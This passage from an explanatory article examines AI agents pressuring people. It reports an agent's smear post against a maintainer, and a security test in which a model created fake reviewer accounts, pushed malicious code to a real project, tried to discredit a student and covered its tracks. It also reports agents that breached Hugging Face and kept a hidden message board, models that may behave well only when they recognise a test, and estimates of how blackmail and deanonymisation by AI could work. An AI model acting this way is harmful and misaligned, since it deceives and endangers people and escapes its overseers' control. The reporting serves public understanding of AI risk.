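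Shambaugh did not give in. The maintainers later decided the proposed improvement wasn't worth making, so they would have rejected the code even if a person had submitted it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it became inactive on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The post persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its blog. Commenters aren't typical of readers. Still, turning strangers against a target is a form of third-party punishment, and an AI doesn't have to make anyone obey it if it can convince enough of them that the target has behaved badly.

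Shambaugh was also an unusually difficult target. He writes that he already knew the author was an AI, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal details from the databases of companies that sell them, and he had time to publish a reply the same day. Someone who knew less about AI agents, or whose employer cared more about online criticism, might have found the attack far more frightening.

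A study of AI misbehaviour outside the laboratory, reported by Milli Chronicle (2026) in March, also includes his case among instances of AI systems trying to influence or pressure people.

### False identities in a security test

A second agent pressured a maintainer that summer, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It gave them access to the real internet and turned off the filters that normally block misuse to find out what they were capable of.

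AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts that later agents found and reused.

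*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 had failed to solve the challenge by the permitted methods. The agent then detected that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and tried to identify the project from which the machine downloaded software. It found a project belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test, and submitted malicious code to it in an attempt to get the machine to download the code.

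A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created several false identities. One claimed to have checked the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent used another false account to try to discredit him. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

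The agent tried to deceive the maintainer but did not threaten him, so this was not blackmail. It tried to make him think that other people had checked the code and were satisfied, much as coup plotters try to convince each soldier that the rest of the army has accepted the coup.

An AI that can either lie or threaten will often have good reason to lie. A maintainer who receives a threat knows at once that somebody is attacking him, but if he sees through a lie, he may conclude only that the code is bad. However, the agent lied in public, which gave Demir the chance to intervene. No stranger could have warned the maintainer about a private threat.

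AISI's mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that describing the agents as "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind their behaviour, since AISI had asked them to hack and they did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to stop it. Mitchell is right that the agents showed no sign of wanting power over anyone. But an agent that doesn't want power might still pressure someone, because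 an ordinary task may require one person's cooperation and the agent may look for a way to get it.

### Excuses for attacking real people

Mythos 5 may have thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation, which would make the incident less worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulated setting. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

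Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. The pattern resembles the excuses that Khursheed and colleagues saw in their small model. A model can state a rule correctly when asked and still produce a reason why the rule doesn't cover what it is about to do. So a model's statement to a tester that it would never blackmail anyone is only weak evidence of what it would do if it had a motive and a target.

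According to Constantin, newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they had become better at noticing tests. If the models behaved well because they recognised a test, they might behave worse in a real situation.

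A month before the incident, Anthropic (2026) had described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5 as "very low" in their system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. A model can pose a low overall risk and still misbehave occasionally, and AISI tested Mythos 5 without its usual filters. But a reader of that summary would hardly have expected a model to invent reviewers and try to discredit a student.

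It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. After four other incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further cases as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Such break-ins are therefore very rare as a share of everything the models do. However, the search looked for models that had reached the internet, not for threats, and most of the records probably gave the model no opportunity for such behaviour.

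OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scientific American reports that agents involved in the breach had used OpenAI's internal software as a message board, where they shared passwords and divided up work for weeks. When OpenAI deleted the board, they built another. The article describes no threats against people, but an agent that can break into an organisation's systems can also read what staff have written there.

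### Finding something to hold over people

The agent that attacked Shambaugh had only public material, and it found nothing seriously damaging. He has asked what an AI could have made him do if it had found something. Many people have used a false name to write things they would not want their employer or family to read. If an AI could work out who they were, it could get leverage over them without breaking into anything.

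Language models have become good at working out personal facts about people and identifying who is behind anonymous accounts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues found that models could use people's Reddit posts to infer facts such as where they lived or what they earned, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous accounts to the people or other accounts behind them. Their best method found up to 68% of the correct matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

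Researchers can score such a test only on people whose identities they already know, so it may leave out those who hide their identities most carefully. The results are still worrying for anyone who relied on nobody making the effort to identify them.

An AI that identifies people correctly 90% of the time would still risk being reported if it blackmailed many of them. Suppose it identifies 500 anonymous authors and threatens each of them with exposure. About 50 of the threats would go to the wrong people, who would have no secret to protect by keeping quiet. If each of them has a 10% chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The AI could avoid this by threatening only the people it was most certain about, but it would then have fewer targets.

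Knowing who wrote something also doesn't necessarily give you leverage over them, as the Stasi's recruiters learned. Many people wouldn't care if a colleague found their old posts. But an AI would have other ways to hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Shambaugh worries about false accusations accompanied by AI-generated pictures.

### Whether people would give in

Both maintainers refused, but this is weak evidence about how people respond to blackmail, because neither received a threat he could have escaped by complying. We are also more likely to hear about people who refuse. If a maintainer quietly accepted an agent's code to avoid a hostile blog post, the approval would look like any other. AISI could read its agents' records to see what they had done, but nobody has comparable records for all the agents people run on their own computers.

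Researchers would struggle to measure compliance properly with human participants because they can't ethically steal people's secrets and threaten to publish them. They could ask people to imagine receiving a threat, but many would probably overestimate their own courage. They could also have an AI threaten to withhold part of the payment for taking part, but losing ten dollars is much less serious than the harm blackmail can threaten, such as the loss of a marriage.

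There is some evidence that some people will obey a machine that has nothing to threaten them with, though fewer than would obey a human. In a 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba with fewer than 30 participants, Derek Cormier and colleagues had either a person or a small humanoid robot tell participants to keep renaming computer files, a very dull job, after they tried to stop. About 86% of those instructed by the person continued to the end, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. But the participants had volunteered for a university study and presumably assumed that the researchers approved of the robot's instructions.

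A threat from an AI might be more frightening than one from a person, or less. The target might think that an AI will never get tired or feel sorry for him. Or he might suspect that it is making things up, as AI systems often do, or hope that somebody will switch it off before it acts. That hope is more realistic with a model running on a company's servers than with one like MJ Rathbun, whose operator nobody could identify.

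In the cases of human extortion, the share of targets who gave in varies widely. Suppose an AI agent deals with 100,000 people who are in its way, decides to threaten 1% of them, and has damaging information about a fifth of those. It can make 200 serious threats. If its targets respond like the Vastaamo patients, of whom about 0.1% paid, probably nobody will give in. If one in ten gives in, as in the earlier example of the network administrators, the AI gets help from 20 people.
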